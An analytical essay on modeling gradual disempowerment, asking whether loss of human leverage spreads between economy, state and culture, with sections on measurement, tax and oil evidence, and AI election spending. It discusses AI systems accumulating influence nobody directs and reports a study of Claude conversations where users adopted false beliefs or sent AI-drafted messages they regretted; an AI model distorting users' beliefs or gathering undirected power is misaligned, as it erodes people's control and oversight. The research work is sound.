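# Modeling how loss of human control spreads between institutions

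## The argument the models are meant to test

Gradual disempowerment is the hypothesis that people will lose influence over their own societies as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces them in one social function after another, without any sudden takeover by machines. The hypothesis starts from the fact that institutions respond to people they depend on. Employers bargain with workers because they need the work, governments answer to taxpayers partly because they need the taxes, and newspapers close if nobody reads them. Human leverage is the power of people to change what an institution does, including by withholding work, money, consent or attention. An institution here is any part of society that a model treats as one unit, from a single court or firm to the whole economy, the state or culture.

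If AI can do the work, an institution may stop needing people, who then lose leverage over it. Someone whose labor no employer wants can still vote, own shares or refuse to watch a show. Those other forms of leverage might make up for the lost one, or they might disappear too because they depended on it. Which happens depends on the links between institutions. Physicists, ecologists and economists have long modeled such links in power grids, ecosystems and banking, but no one has yet validated a model of this kind for human leverage, and the argument it would have to test exists mostly in prose.

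### Why institutions have served people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues coined the term in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025). They claim that economies, states and cultures have mostly produced outcomes that people want, partly because people make deliberate choices, such as how to vote and what to buy, and partly because these institutions need human labor and thinking. An institution that treats people badly enough therefore damages itself. They think this dependence is easy to underrate because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Even the worst regimes in history needed soldiers, farmers and clerks, which left people some influence, and a regime that could not keep them alive eventually collapsed.

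AI can remove institutions' need for people, and it does so differently in each of the three large institutions. In the economy, a firm that replaces its staff with cheaper AI can undercut a firm that doesn't, so the other firm does the same or closes. People then earn less and have less to spend, which gives companies less reason to make what they want.

For the state, the mechanism is taxation. A government funded mainly by taxes on AI profits no longer depends on taxing its citizens' labor, and Kulveit and colleagues expect it to have little incentive to keep them represented.

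Culture is the least obvious case. Customs and beliefs compete for followers, and in the past a culture did not last long unless it kept its members alive and able to work. The researcher Tom Davidson, who disputes much of the paper, praises this point in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Once machines do the work, a culture can drift toward ideas that harm the people who hold them while the society around it keeps functioning.

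### Three reasons the institutions may not keep one another in check

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that the institutions' ability to correct one another will be enough. For example, voters can tell the state to act if people can no longer earn a living, and the public can shame a company.

The first claim is that the influence institutions have on each other does not inherently favor human interests. Money can buy regulation that protects workers or regulation that speeds up their replacement. Companies that gain from replacing people will use their growing wealth to shape policy and public opinion, and friendlier policy will make them even wealthier.

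However, a link that can spread loss of human control from the economy to the state can also help preserve that control, and three institutions that start out serving people might help one another continue to do so. Kulveit and colleagues show how a downward loop could run, but not that it is stronger than the loop that keeps things as they are. Verbal argument alone probably cannot settle that, because it depends on how strong each link is and how large the first loss is.

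The argument's second reason is that using one institution to fix another shifts the burden onto the one that does the fixing. For example, when a state replaces lost wages with payments, people come to depend on the state for their income. The repair may work, but it leaves people more exposed if the institution they now depend on stops serving them.

Finally, institutions of every kind face the same incentives. A company, a ministry and a film studio can each save money or gain an advantage by replacing people with AI, and each has rivals who will do so if it holds back. An institution under this pressure is poorly placed to protect others from it.

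The argument is entirely verbal, and the paper contains no equations. Later in 2025 the six authors published a conference version under the heading *Position*, the label that the International Conference on Machine Learning gives to papers that argue for a view. They call for the missing work, including research to find thresholds and to measure how the institutions interact. David Duvenaud, one of the six and a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin in August 2025 that he puts the chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100 at 70 to 80 percent. This estimate is a personal judgment about the whole future and is not based on a model of how loss of control spreads between institutions.

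### Losing the capacity to respond

People can fail to notice and stop losses of control as they spread. *Disempowerment spirals as a likely mechanism for existential catastrophe* (Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) describes one way this can happen. A disempowerment spiral is a feedback loop in which a threat weakens the capacity to respond to it. The paper's main example is a city that slowly falls under the control of organized crime. The criminals intimidate witnesses, corrupt the police and build a reputation that silences opponents, and each success makes the next one easier.

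An invented example shows why timing matters. Suppose the city's police can investigate 100 cases a month, and the gang commits 40 offenses a month. Every month that nobody acts, intimidation reduces police capacity by five cases, and the gang's monthly offenses rise by five. After three months the police can handle 85 cases against 55 offenses, and a determined campaign would still succeed. After six months capacity and offenses are equal, at 70 each. From then on the police fall further behind each month, although at month six they still have 70 percent of their original capacity and will not lose the last of it until month twenty.

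Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt likewise conclude, in general terms, that the point of no return typically comes well before the worst outcome and that people usually cannot tell when they pass it. One spiral can have several such points. In a pandemic, for example, the point when nobody can contain the infection any longer comes before the point when key institutions fail.

They divide the capacity to respond into reasoning (noticing the problem and working out what to do), implementation (doing it) and, for groups, coordination (doing it together). This division helps connect their essay with the three institutions. If AI gives a state new power over what its citizens read and believe, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, people may still see what is happening and still have money and votes, yet find it harder to act together. Damage to a general capacity also exposes people to other threats. HIV,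 for example, destroys the immune system, so that otherwise minor infections become fatal.

The essay is a set of examples, and Raymond D and Cotton-Barratt concede they have no tight argument that most threats to humanity's survival take this form. Modelers can take a narrower lesson from it, that the power to repair an institution should be able to shrink in the model, because a model that holds that power constant will put the point of no return too late.

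### The basic concepts

A railway can illustrate most of the vocabulary. Each train is a node, one of the units that a network model connects, and it can be on time or late. The modeler decides how much each node covers. A whole line could be one node instead, and the state could be one node or be split into a parliament, a tax office and several courts.

A coupling is a link through which a change in one node causes a change in another. Suppose the 18:10 train waits for passengers from the 17:30. If the 17:30 is ten minutes late, the 18:10 leaves six minutes late. This coupling has a direction, because a late 18:10 doesn't make the 17:30 late. It has a strength of six tenths and a delay of about forty minutes. Its sign is positive because lateness in one train causes lateness in the other. The sign would be negative if one train's late arrival freed a platform and let another leave early.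 Between institutions, a coupling transmits changes in human leverage.

In a cascade, loss of human control in one institution causes loss in the next, and so on. Train delays can spread the same way, as when the 18:10 holds up the 19:00, which holds up the night train. If each train passes on six tenths of its delay, ten minutes become six, then 3.6, and eventually too few to notice. But a small delay can grow enough to disrupt the whole timetable if each train passes on more than it received.

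A tipping point works like a light switch. A gentle push does nothing, but a slightly harder one flips the switch, and the pressure at which it flips is the tipping point. The light stays on after the finger is removed, until someone pushes the switch back. This is an example of hysteresis, which means that pressure must fall well below the tipping point before the old state returns. A local newspaper can behave the same way. It may lose readers for ten years with little visible change and then close within a month, and regaining the last few hundred readers it lost would not reopen it.

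The most important distinction for judging a model is between spread and common cause. On a snowy evening every train runs late, though no train has delayed any other. Snow is a common cause, an outside pressure that acts on all the nodes at once. The arrivals board alone may not show whether snow or missed connections caused the delays, and the remedies differ. Longer waits between connecting trains will stop delays from spreading, but they won't prevent the delays that snow causes directly.

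The order of events is weaker evidence of a cascade than it seems. If the snow moves from west to east, the western trains run late first and the eastern ones follow, as they would in a cascade. AI could produce the same pattern. Firms may adopt it within months and courts over years, so that people lose leverage over the economy first and the state later, even if the two are not coupled. Better evidence would come from a night without snow on which one train breaks down, or from a society in which one institution stopped needing people while the pressure on the others stayed the same.

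Kulveit and colleagues rely on both kinds of explanation. Bought regulation and shifted burdens are couplings, and the incentive for companies, ministries and studios to save money with AI is a common cause. Their conclusion that the institutions may go wrong together could therefore be true even if nothing spreads between them.

### What a model has to answer

In Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen discussed the paper and was far from convinced that loss of human control in one institution causes loss in another. He asked when humans were ever in control, and he pointed out that people were already copying a leading Chinese AI model for very little money. He expects a fairly decentralized future with checks and balances and plenty of human ownership. Wide ownership would help keep regulation from being bought, because ordinary people would have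 their own economic power to use in politics. It would help less against competitive pressure, since small owners have the same reason as large ones to hand decisions to AI. There is a separate dispute over whether people are still disempowered if power passes to only a few of them.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička raised a more detailed objection in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026). He argues that gradual scenarios include only feedback that reinforces the danger and leave out feedback that would slow it. He expects conflict, as when English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm laborers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters bargained over AI in 2023. In the vocabulary above, he is asking for negative couplings, in which people who lose leverage over their employers organize and so gain leverage over the state.

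Jedlička also uses the bank run to argue that people's beliefs about AI may lead them to react before it has replaced them, just as customers who think a bank is about to fail will empty it even if its accounts were sound. He accepts that the machine-breaking often had only a short-lived effect. So his cases show that resistance happens, which is enough to fault a model that leaves it out, but they are little evidence of how strong it would be. On his reading, Kulveit and colleagues assume that a security apparatus equipped with AI would contain a revolt. The disagreement is partly about whether people organize faster than they lose the capacity to do so.

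If loss does spread, a model must also include the links through which it spreads. *Memetic Capture* (2026) starts with culture. It argues that distorted values produce distorted politics, which produces bad economic regulation, which speeds up the adoption of AI and distorts culture further. As evidence it points to the political effects of social media algorithms, for which it cites a single work from 2014. Kulveit and colleagues give more weight to companies' influence on the state and culture. The two accounts describe much the same loop, and its overall strength doesn't depend on the starting point. They differ on where loss first occurs, and therefore on what to watch.

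A third question is how far the loss goes. Kulveit and colleagues describe a disempowerment that would be global and permanent. Jedlička thinks this assumes too uniform a rollout, and he expects the United States, the European Union and China to follow different paths because their institutions differ. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes low influence at a given moment from the permanent absence of any realistic means to restore it. Dependence on AI, on this account, need not lead to either. To support the claim that the loss would be permanent, a model would have to show a tipping point with strong hysteresis or some other trap.

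In October 2026, Kulveit and colleagues still stated on their website that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping the process. The hypothesis had by then reached a general audience. CBS News ran a feature that month, *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop*, and Landymore (2026) reported on it the next day in *Experts Warn of Humans Becoming Empty Vessels Controlled by AI*, quoting a company founder who wants "a whole-of-society approach". Where to begin depends on how the losses arise. If they spread along couplings, the natural remedy is a firebreak, meaning a rule, a reserve or a separation that keeps loss in one institution from reaching another. If a common pressure causes most of them, a firebreak between the economy and the state would protect very little, and the effort would have to go into reducing the pressure itself or protecting each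 institution separately.

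## Choosing what to measure as human leverage

To test whether a loss of leverage spreads, researchers first have to decide what counts as a loss. A model needs a measure of leverage for each institution, and there are at least three candidates. Formal authority is who may decide under the law or the rules. Effective influence is whether outcomes change when people want something else. Withdrawal power is how much it would harm an institution if people stopped cooperating. People rarely distinguish these when they talk about "control" because the three usually change together, but automation can make them diverge.

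### One agency, three readings

A hypothetical agency decides 10,000 disability claims a month, with 200 caseworkers handling 50 claims each. It then buys software that recommends a decision on every claim, and keeps only 20 caseworkers to check and sign the results. The law still requires an official's signature on each decision.

An auditor can easily measure formal authority by reading the law and counting signatures, but measuring effective influence takes an experiment. The auditor could ask caseworkers to judge 400 claims without seeing the software's recommendations, and later send the same claims through the normal process. Only the claims on which the caseworkers and the software disagree are informative. Suppose there are 50 of these, and the agency's final decisions match the caseworkers' original judgments on five, because each caseworker now has 500 files a month to sign and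 must write a report to overrule the software.

The auditor would measure withdrawal power by asking what a strike would do. A week without the original 200 caseworkers left a quarter of the month's claims undecided. The remaining 20 sign off on every payment, but if they refused, three managers could clear the week's claims themselves, since each signature takes two minutes.

| What the auditor measures | Before | After |
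|---|---|---|
| Formal authority: decisions that an official signs | 100% | 100% |
| Effective influence: contested claims that go the caseworkers' way | 100% | 10% |
| Withdrawal power: claims that a one-week strike leaves undecided | 2,500 | 0 |

All these readings are for the caseworkers. The minister in charge, however, has gained effective influence, because a new rule now reaches every decision overnight instead of after a year of retraining. Claimants never had much withdrawal power over the agency, since they need the money. They relied on appeals, their votes and caseworkers willing to listen, and the software has removed most of that last source of influence.

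Effective influence is closest to what the hypothesis predicts people will lose. Formal authority and withdrawal power are two of its sources, and a modeler should keep them as separate variables. Legal rights alone are a poor guide to effective influence because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, formal authority could persist after that influence has disappeared. Of the three, AI most directly reduces withdrawal power, by making people replaceable.

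Effective influence and withdrawal power are both hard to observe. If the software and the caseworkers always agreed, nobody could tell whether the agency was following its staff or ignoring them. A union whose strike threats work doesn't have to carry them out, so a year without strikes may mean that the union is strong or that it has given up.

### A scale from 0 to 1

The same analysis, published in October 2026, proposes a single number for effective human agency, from 0 (no meaningful agency) to 1 (strong effective influence). It measures people's practical ability to shape important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements that govern AI. The score can be high even if people don't supervise every action or understand every system.

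Revision is a useful fourth reading. If the agency has kept its old procedures and could rehire caseworkers within a few months, its dependence on the software is less serious than the table suggests. The scale covers only the current level of human agency, and the analysis treats the probability of avoiding a permanent loss separately.

The scale is uncalibrated, as the analysis acknowledges, so the estimated strength of the coupling between two institutions depends on how an assessor assigns scores. Suppose the economy's score falls from 1 to 0.6 and the state's then falls from 1 to 0.8. A loss of 0.4 has caused a loss of 0.2, so the coupling strength is 0.5. A second assessor who agrees about everything that happened but scores the economy at 0.36 would get a strength of about 0.31. Anyone who uses the scale therefore has to tie its points to observable events, for example by giving a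 score of 0.5 to an agency whose staff prevail in half of all contested cases.

### The proposed indicators

Kulveit and colleagues suggest several things that could be counted, but they concede that many of the systems in question have no external reference point for judging the result.

The labor share, the part of national income or output that workers receive as pay, has by far the best data. Kulveit and colleagues describe the US share as stable at around 60 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) for over a century. The official series that covers only businesses outside farming looks less stable. It fell from 66.2 percent at the end of 1960 to 53.7 percent in early 2026, according to Phillips's *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). It has since fallen further, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent,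 in second quarter 2026*.

This decline is not clear evidence that gradual disempowerment is under way, because most of it came before today's AI systems. The share had already dropped to between 54 and 57 percent for most of the period since 2010. GDN Online attributes the long decline to weaker unions and the move of well-paid manufacturing jobs abroad. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* that Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks even the recent productivity gains predate AI.

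The labor share is also a weak measure of withdrawal power. Air traffic controllers can ground a country's flights by refusing to work, though they earn a tiny fraction of national pay. Millions of people in easily filled jobs earn far more in total but can stop very little. And the share falls whenever profits grow faster than pay, even if pay is rising.

An AI share of GDP would treat AI as separate from labor and capital. National accounts credit income to workers and owners and record none for AI, so a statistician would have to decide how much of a company's profit came from AI's work. Spending on AI is easier to find. Investment in AI hardware in the US national accounts is $697 billion above its 2022 level, or 2.1 percent of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs figures reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026). This measures what companies spend to build AI, not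 what AI earns or who directs it. Even if AI's share of GDP were very large, people could still be in control if they owned the systems and told them what to do.

The share of major corporate decisions that AI makes comes closest to measuring effective influence, but it is hard to say who made a decision. At the invented agency, the AI share would be zero by a count of signatures and 90 percent by the test on contested claims. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports from a US Census Bureau survey that 45 percent of the firms that use AI use it in strategy and business development. This figure measures only use, so a manager who asks a chatbot to find holes in her plan counts the same as one who adopts the chatbot's plan unread.

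Kulveit and colleagues would also track how much widely consumed content is made by people, as a sign of who supplies culture. This requires audience figures, most of which the platforms hold, and a reliable way to tell who made a work, which gets harder as more people write and draw with AI. Even with perfect data, the measure could mislead, because it would count videos a person makes purely to please a recommendation algorithm as human influence but exclude a film that an AI system generated to one person's exact instructions.

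The complexity of laws is a proxy for whether people can still understand the rules they live under. Statutes are public, so anyone can count their words and cross-references. But laws had been growing for a long time before AI, and an AI assistant may help citizens understand statutes that only lawyers could follow before. Simple laws can also leave citizens with no influence, as when a one-line law lets a minister do whatever she likes.

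### Why AI adoption is a poor substitute

Modelers may use figures on AI adoption instead, because they are plentiful and current. By late 2026, a quarter of US business establishments used AI, according to the Census figures that Lichtenberg reports, but this number depends heavily on the survey question. The economist Alex Tabarrok notes in *AI and Employment* (2026) that the Census Bureau first asked only about AI used to produce goods and services. When it broadened the question to any business function in November 2025, measured adoption rose from about 10 to about 18 percent. Around the same time, about 41 percent of individuals reported using generative AI for work, according to Allen (2026) in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

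Firms report that very little of this use has displaced workers so far. Bonney and colleagues found that two thirds of the firms using AI used it only to help with tasks, and that 2 percent reported cutting jobs because of it. Tabarrok shows that the share reporting job cuts was 2.6 percent two years earlier, when about 5 percent of firms used AI. In both surveys, slightly more firms reported adding jobs than cutting them. A model that treated adoption as loss of leverage would have shown a steep decline in human leverage over those two years.

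Bonney and colleagues found more job cuts at firms that had spread AI across many functions and invested in operations around it. After accounting for both, they found no significant link between job cuts and workers' use of AI in their own tasks. These are correlations, but they suggest that a modeler should track how deeply a firm has built AI into its operations and give much less weight to whether its staff use a chatbot.

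Layoff counts also have problems. Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, but Lichtenberg notes that this omits hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. US employers attributed a record 38,579 announced cuts to AI in May 2026 and only 1,265 in October. A swing that large probably reflects what companies choose to say as well as what they do. Meanwhile, construction work tied to data centers is 319,000 jobs above trend. Those builders and electricians may well have more withdrawal power than before, though only until the buildings are finished.

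Adoption figures can also miss a loss of human leverage. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage because AI alternatives are available, and an employer can cite those alternatives in a wage negotiation without adopting them. They also expect people and firms to invest less in skills that AI might soon take over, which would shrink human capacity before any AI system did the work.

### When people defer to AI

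Effective influence is flawed as a definition because it takes people's wishes as given. If a minister asks a chatbot what she should want and then gets it, her influence looks complete. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) collected evidence on a similar problem. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values.

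A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers measured the potential for disempowerment. A doctor's control over prescriptions and information creates a similar potential for harm, whether or not the doctor abuses it. The researchers took 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, from one week in December 2025. A small model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a larger model rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each of the three dimensions. To protect privacy, a further step grouped similar conversations and summarized the groups. More than 95 percent of the larger model's ratings fell within one level of a human rater's, a fairly loose standard on a scale with only four levels.

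Severe potential was rare. Anthropic estimates that it occurred in about one conversation in 1,300 for distorted beliefs, one in 2,100 for value judgments and one in 6,000 for actions. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and about 5 percent of those on society and culture, but in under 1 percent of those on software development.

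Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that the potential had become real. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In 0.018 percent, they had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted, which they then regretted. The true rates are probably higher, since someone who regrets a message a month later has little reason to tell the chatbot.

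Among conversations that users chose to rate, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say why, though a change in who leaves ratings might explain it. Users rated conversations with this potential above average. Ratings fell below average when there were signs that someone had actually acted against their values, but stayed high when users had come to believe something false. User satisfaction is therefore a bad measure of leverage.

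None of these rates can serve as a score for the economy or the state, because under this definition even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values. The data also cover only one week of use of one company's product, and that company's own model rated them. For a modeler, the rates are mainly a warning that an institution may keep responding to what people ask for while AI increasingly shapes what they ask for.

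The researchers describe one way this could reach institutions. Before AI replaces people outright, teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone. If the human members of those teams defer too much, important work could drift away from human values while humans still hold the jobs, and measuring the labor share would not detect the change.

### Whose leverage?

So far "people" has meant caseworkers, ministers, claimants and chatbot users, but some of these groups can gain leverage while others lose it. Davidson's main objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* rests on this possibility. He argues that the convincing versions of the hypothesis either depend on misaligned AI, meaning AI that doesn't pursue what people intended, or end with power in the hands of a few humans. He can imagine everyone losing power even though AI is well aligned, but guesses that this is ten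 times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

Davidson argues that if AI ends wages and AI systems earn none themselves, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between easily copied workers might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and states could tax whatever was left. People with money would then decide which culture sells. Davidson also finds it hard to see how the few dozen people who run the leading governments and AI companies would lose control, because they would have truthful AI advisers to warn them and would be few enough to strike a deal.

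A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author replied beneath the essay with the example of His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, the British tax authority. It collects money in the name of the king, who has almost no say in how it is spent, although his predecessors had a real say. Owners and officials could end up in the same position, particularly if AI systems serve the institution and not the person at its head. Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I was executed and James II was deposed. That is a fair objection to the word "gradual", but the example still shows how far formal authority can outlast influence.

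A seemingly stronger reply is that even if aligned AI exists, competitors might use misaligned systems because they perform better or cost less. Misalignment would then be a result of the competitive pressure that Kulveit and colleagues describe, rather than a rival explanation. Davidson accepts that a version with mildly misaligned AI that does not seek power is coherent, and he found it more convincing than he expected when he tried to make the best case for it.

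Defenders can also concede that some humans may keep control and still argue that losses of control spread between institutions. Davidson himself allows that economic, political and cultural losses could reinforce one another until a small elite held nearly all power, without anyone in that elite having set out to seize it. Everyone else would still be disempowered, and the couplings between institutions would be the same.

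A model with a single variable for human influence can't show influence shifting from most people to a small group. Suppose influence over the economy totals 100 points. Before automation, most people together hold 80 points, and a small group of owners and officials holds 20. Afterward, most people hold 25, the small group holds 70, and AI systems that nobody directs hold 5. The variable falls only from 100 to 95, although most people have together lost more than two thirds of their influence.

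The error carries over to the next institution. Suppose influence over the state starts with the same 80 and 20 points, and each group gains or loses half a point in the state for every point it gains or loses in the economy. The one-variable model predicts that humans lose 2.5 points of influence over the state. If the modeler tracks the groups separately, most people lose 27.5 points and the small group gains 25. The one-variable model therefore shows almost none of the large transfer that has spread from the economy to the state.

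Davidson and Kulveit et al. could both expect most people to lose influence, but they disagree about whether owners and officials would keep that influence. To represent this disagreement, a modeler needs at least three quantities for each institution: the influence of most people, the influence of owners and officials, and the influence of AI systems that neither group directs.

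## Mapping the links between institutions

A modeler who measures leverage separately for most people, for owners and officials, and for AI systems that neither group directs can then ask how a change of leverage in one institution alters leverage in another. Accounts of gradual disempowerment usually describe these links in words, such as "money buys politics". To model them, the modeler needs to specify each link's direction, sign, strength and delay, and note the evidence for it.

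### From a sentence to a coupling

For example, one claim is that a state living on taxes from AI profits will have little reason to keep its citizens represented. The modeler first names two measurable quantities, such as the share of public revenue that comes from taxes on pay and the share of contested government decisions that go the way most people want. The link runs from revenue to decisions. Its sign is positive because the two shares fall together, and its strength is how many percentage points the second share falls for each point the first one falls. The claim doesn't specify the delay, which could be one election or two generations. If the only evidence for the link is an argument, the modeler should record that too.

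"Money buys politics" is incomplete because it describes a gain for owners but not how that gain becomes a loss for most people. For example, a company that lobbies for quicker warehouse permits may succeed without overriding anyone else's wishes.

Kulveit and colleagues provide a starting list of links in an appendix, which describes how the economy, the state and culture each affect the other two. It gives mechanisms for all six links but no strengths or delays. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) provides a finer checklist, with four actors (people, the state, enterprises and advanced AI systems) and five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical). Combining the twelve ordered pairs of actors with the five kinds of power gives a grid of 60 boxes. Most will stay empty for lack of evidence, but the grid helps a modeler catch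 omissions. For instance, a map of only the economy, the state and culture has no arrow from the state to people, although a state that pays people's incomes gains power over them.

### Taxation and representation

The link from taxation to political participation has the best evidence, which comes from an experiment in the Democratic Republic of Congo. In 2016 a provincial government tried for the first time to tax ordinary property owners across the city of Kananga, and it randomized which of the city's 356 neighborhoods its collectors would visit. The collectors went door to door, wrote a tax number on each house and asked for payment on the spot. Owners in the other neighborhoods were still supposed to go to the tax ministry themselves. Weigel (2020), in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation*, reports that 11.6 percent of owners paid in the visited neighborhoods and 0.1 percent in the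 rest.

Weigel then counted who came to town hall meetings or dropped off a written evaluation of the government. Participation was about 5 percentage points higher in the taxed neighborhoods, an increase of 31 percent, even though taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income. He measured participation an average of eight months after the collectors' visits, and the effect showed no sign of fading.

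The coupling strength depends on whether participation is compared with tax payment or tax registration. The campaign raised participation by five points and tax payment by 11.5 points, which gives a strength of about 0.43. But people who paid were no more likely to participate than people who didn't. Participation was associated with being on the tax register, and the campaign raised registration by 78.8 points, which gives a strength of only 0.06. The smaller figure better fits Weigel's preferred explanation, that a demand for taxes gives people something to bargain with. Most comments at the meetings asked for better services or more say in exchange for future payment. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion, "so why should we pay?"

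The experiment measured people's demands, which a government can ignore. It also introduced a tax, whereas the worry about AI is that taxes on people will become unimportant. Citizens who have had representation for generations might keep demanding it long after the state stops needing their money, so the link may be weaker or slower in that direction.

Laboratory studies help explain why taxes matter. In experiments in Uganda, described in *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability*, taxation raised people's willingness to punish leaders by 12 percent overall and by 30 percent among those with the most experience of paying taxes. The paper's proposed explanation is that people hate losing money they have already earned. *Accountability and taxation* separates the effect of citizens earning the money by working from the effect of their holding it before the state takes it. Demand for accountability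 rose when both conditions were present. If the state taxed AI profits, citizens would not have earned the money through work or held it beforehand.

In *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, Martínez (2016) compared the effects of extra revenue from local property taxes and oil royalties in Colombian municipalities. The tax increases came from updates to the land register, so they are less likely to reflect well-run towns choosing to collect more. He found that the extra tax revenue improved local public services, and he interprets the comparison as evidence that taxation improves government.

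If representation also made people more willing to pay taxes, the two links would form a closed loop, meaning a path of couplings that leads back to where it started. Grieco, Kamara and colleagues (2025), in *Participation, Legitimacy and Fiscal Capacity in Weak States*, tested this in Sierra Leone by inviting residents to take part in budget decisions. According to a summary from the International Growth Centre, the residents saw the government as more legitimate but were, on average, no more likely to pay. Payment rose by 7.4 points among supporters of the mayor's party and fell by 4 points among opponents. A model that gave this return link a single strength would set it to zero and leave out the opposite effects on the two groups.

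### Oil as a stand-in for AI profits

Oil offers a test at the scale of whole countries. A government with enough oil revenue can rely much less on taxing its citizens, as a government with enough revenue from AI could. Political scientists call such a country a rentier state and have argued since the 1970s over how oil affects its politics.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, Ross (2001) studied 113 countries from 1971 to 1997. When a country's dependence on oil exports rose by one standard deviation, its score on a ten-point democracy scale fell by 0.49 points over five years. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring the government less easy revenue, had no such effect. The estimated harm was much smaller in richer countries. For a country of 20 million people that discovers $10 billion a year of oil, Ross's model predicts a loss of 0.93 points if income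 per person is $800 a year but only 0.16 points if it is $8,000.

The weakness is that oil countries differ from other countries in many lasting ways, any of which could explain why they are less democratic. A fixed-effects model deals with this by comparing each country only with itself at other times. Ross reports in a footnote that his oil effect is not statistically significant in such a model. Ten years later, Haber and Menaldo built much longer historical series and followed countries over time in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). They found no association between growing reliance on resources and authoritarian rule, and many of their tests suggested that resources helped democracy.

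Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalyzed the same data and concluded that both sides were partly right. They found no strong sign of harm until the 1970s. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic at more than twice the rate of oil producers, and the difference remained when they included fixed effects. They attribute the change to governments seizing control of the oil industry in the 1970s, because foreign companies had kept most of the profits until then. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, dispute even this narrower finding. They argue that the harm is mostly confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula, and that it disappears once they correct for small oil principalities being in the data only because they survived as states. Oil producers in Latin America, meanwhile, became democratic.

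If Andersen and Ross are right, the strength of this link depends on who gets the profits from AI. As long as companies keep them, the state still needs taxes on pay, and the danger comes from the companies' political influence. If the state collected most of the profits, it would look more like the oil states after 1980.

The comparison with oil states can overstate or understate the link. Most of the dispute is about dictatorships that failed to become democratic, which is weak evidence that an established democracy would decay. Ross himself sees no discernible harm from large oil discoveries in Norway, Britain or the United States. But even the richest oil state has needed people to staff its police and ministries. AI could remove that need too, so the oil record may understate the link.

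### Bargaining power at work

Workers who can stop production may win political concessions as well as higher wages. Kulveit and colleagues cite the historical argument that states extended schooling and political rights because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. They also point to South Korea and Taiwan, where they say investment in education and the rule of law helped bring democracy roughly two generations later. A modeler can infer from this that the link from workers' bargaining power to political influence is positive and takes decades to act, but not how strong it is. Countries that industrialize also become richer and more urban, so it is hard to say how much bargaining power contributed.

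Evidence from oil states offers a little support. Ross quotes the political scientist Ronald Inglehart's remark that if wealth alone produced democracy, Kuwait and Libya would be model democracies. Inglehart argues that skilled, specialized workers have more bargaining power against elites, and that oil wealth creates few such workers. The residents of Kananga bargained with taxes they had not yet paid, which is similar to threatening to withhold labor. Showing that withheld labor has the same effect in a rich democracy would take a different study, ideally one that follows regions where workers lost bargaining power for reasons unrelated to politics.

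Automation may also change the links between institutions. Kulveit and colleagues note that stigma against an industry can cripple its ability to hire, which is one way culture restrains the economy. An industry that runs on AI workers depends less on its reputation among graduates. A modeler who estimates this link from past decades would therefore overstate how much it restrains firms that have automated.

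### Company wealth and politics

Campaign spending is the easiest political use of company money to count, and the US midterm elections of November 2026 were the AI industry's first large test of it. Much of the money went through super PACs, groups that may spend unlimited sums on an election as long as they don't coordinate with a candidate. The morning after the vote, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, calculated that the side backed by cryptocurrency and AI money had lost nine of the twelve competitive races called so far. The groups had spent $74.7 million on the losing sides and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reported that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost.

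White's totals don't justify setting the coupling to zero, because they combine two industries and the AI groups largely stayed out of the contests she counted. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes how these groups changed tactics when they met hostility from voters of both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), Sledge's analysis found that only 5 percent of their direct spending went to contested general election races. So the heavy losses in White's tally probably reflect cryptocurrency money more than AI money.

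The AI groups spent far more in the primaries, where the two largest networks spent a combined $50.7 million. Of that, $21.3 million went for or against Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress who had written an AI regulation bill in the New York legislature. He lost, but thought the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Leading the Future wants lighter regulation, while Public First campaigns for AI safety, and its nonprofit arm had received $20 million from Anthropic, as reported in Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Company money therefore went to both sides, and a model that treats "AI companies" as one actor would not capture this.

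Election results are also a poor measure of influence, because the groups choose where to spend and nobody knows how the same races would have gone without them. Money can have an effect even before anyone spends it. A lawmaker might soften a bill to avoid becoming the next target, which election results wouldn't show. Leading the Future's network still had $34 million unspent in late October.

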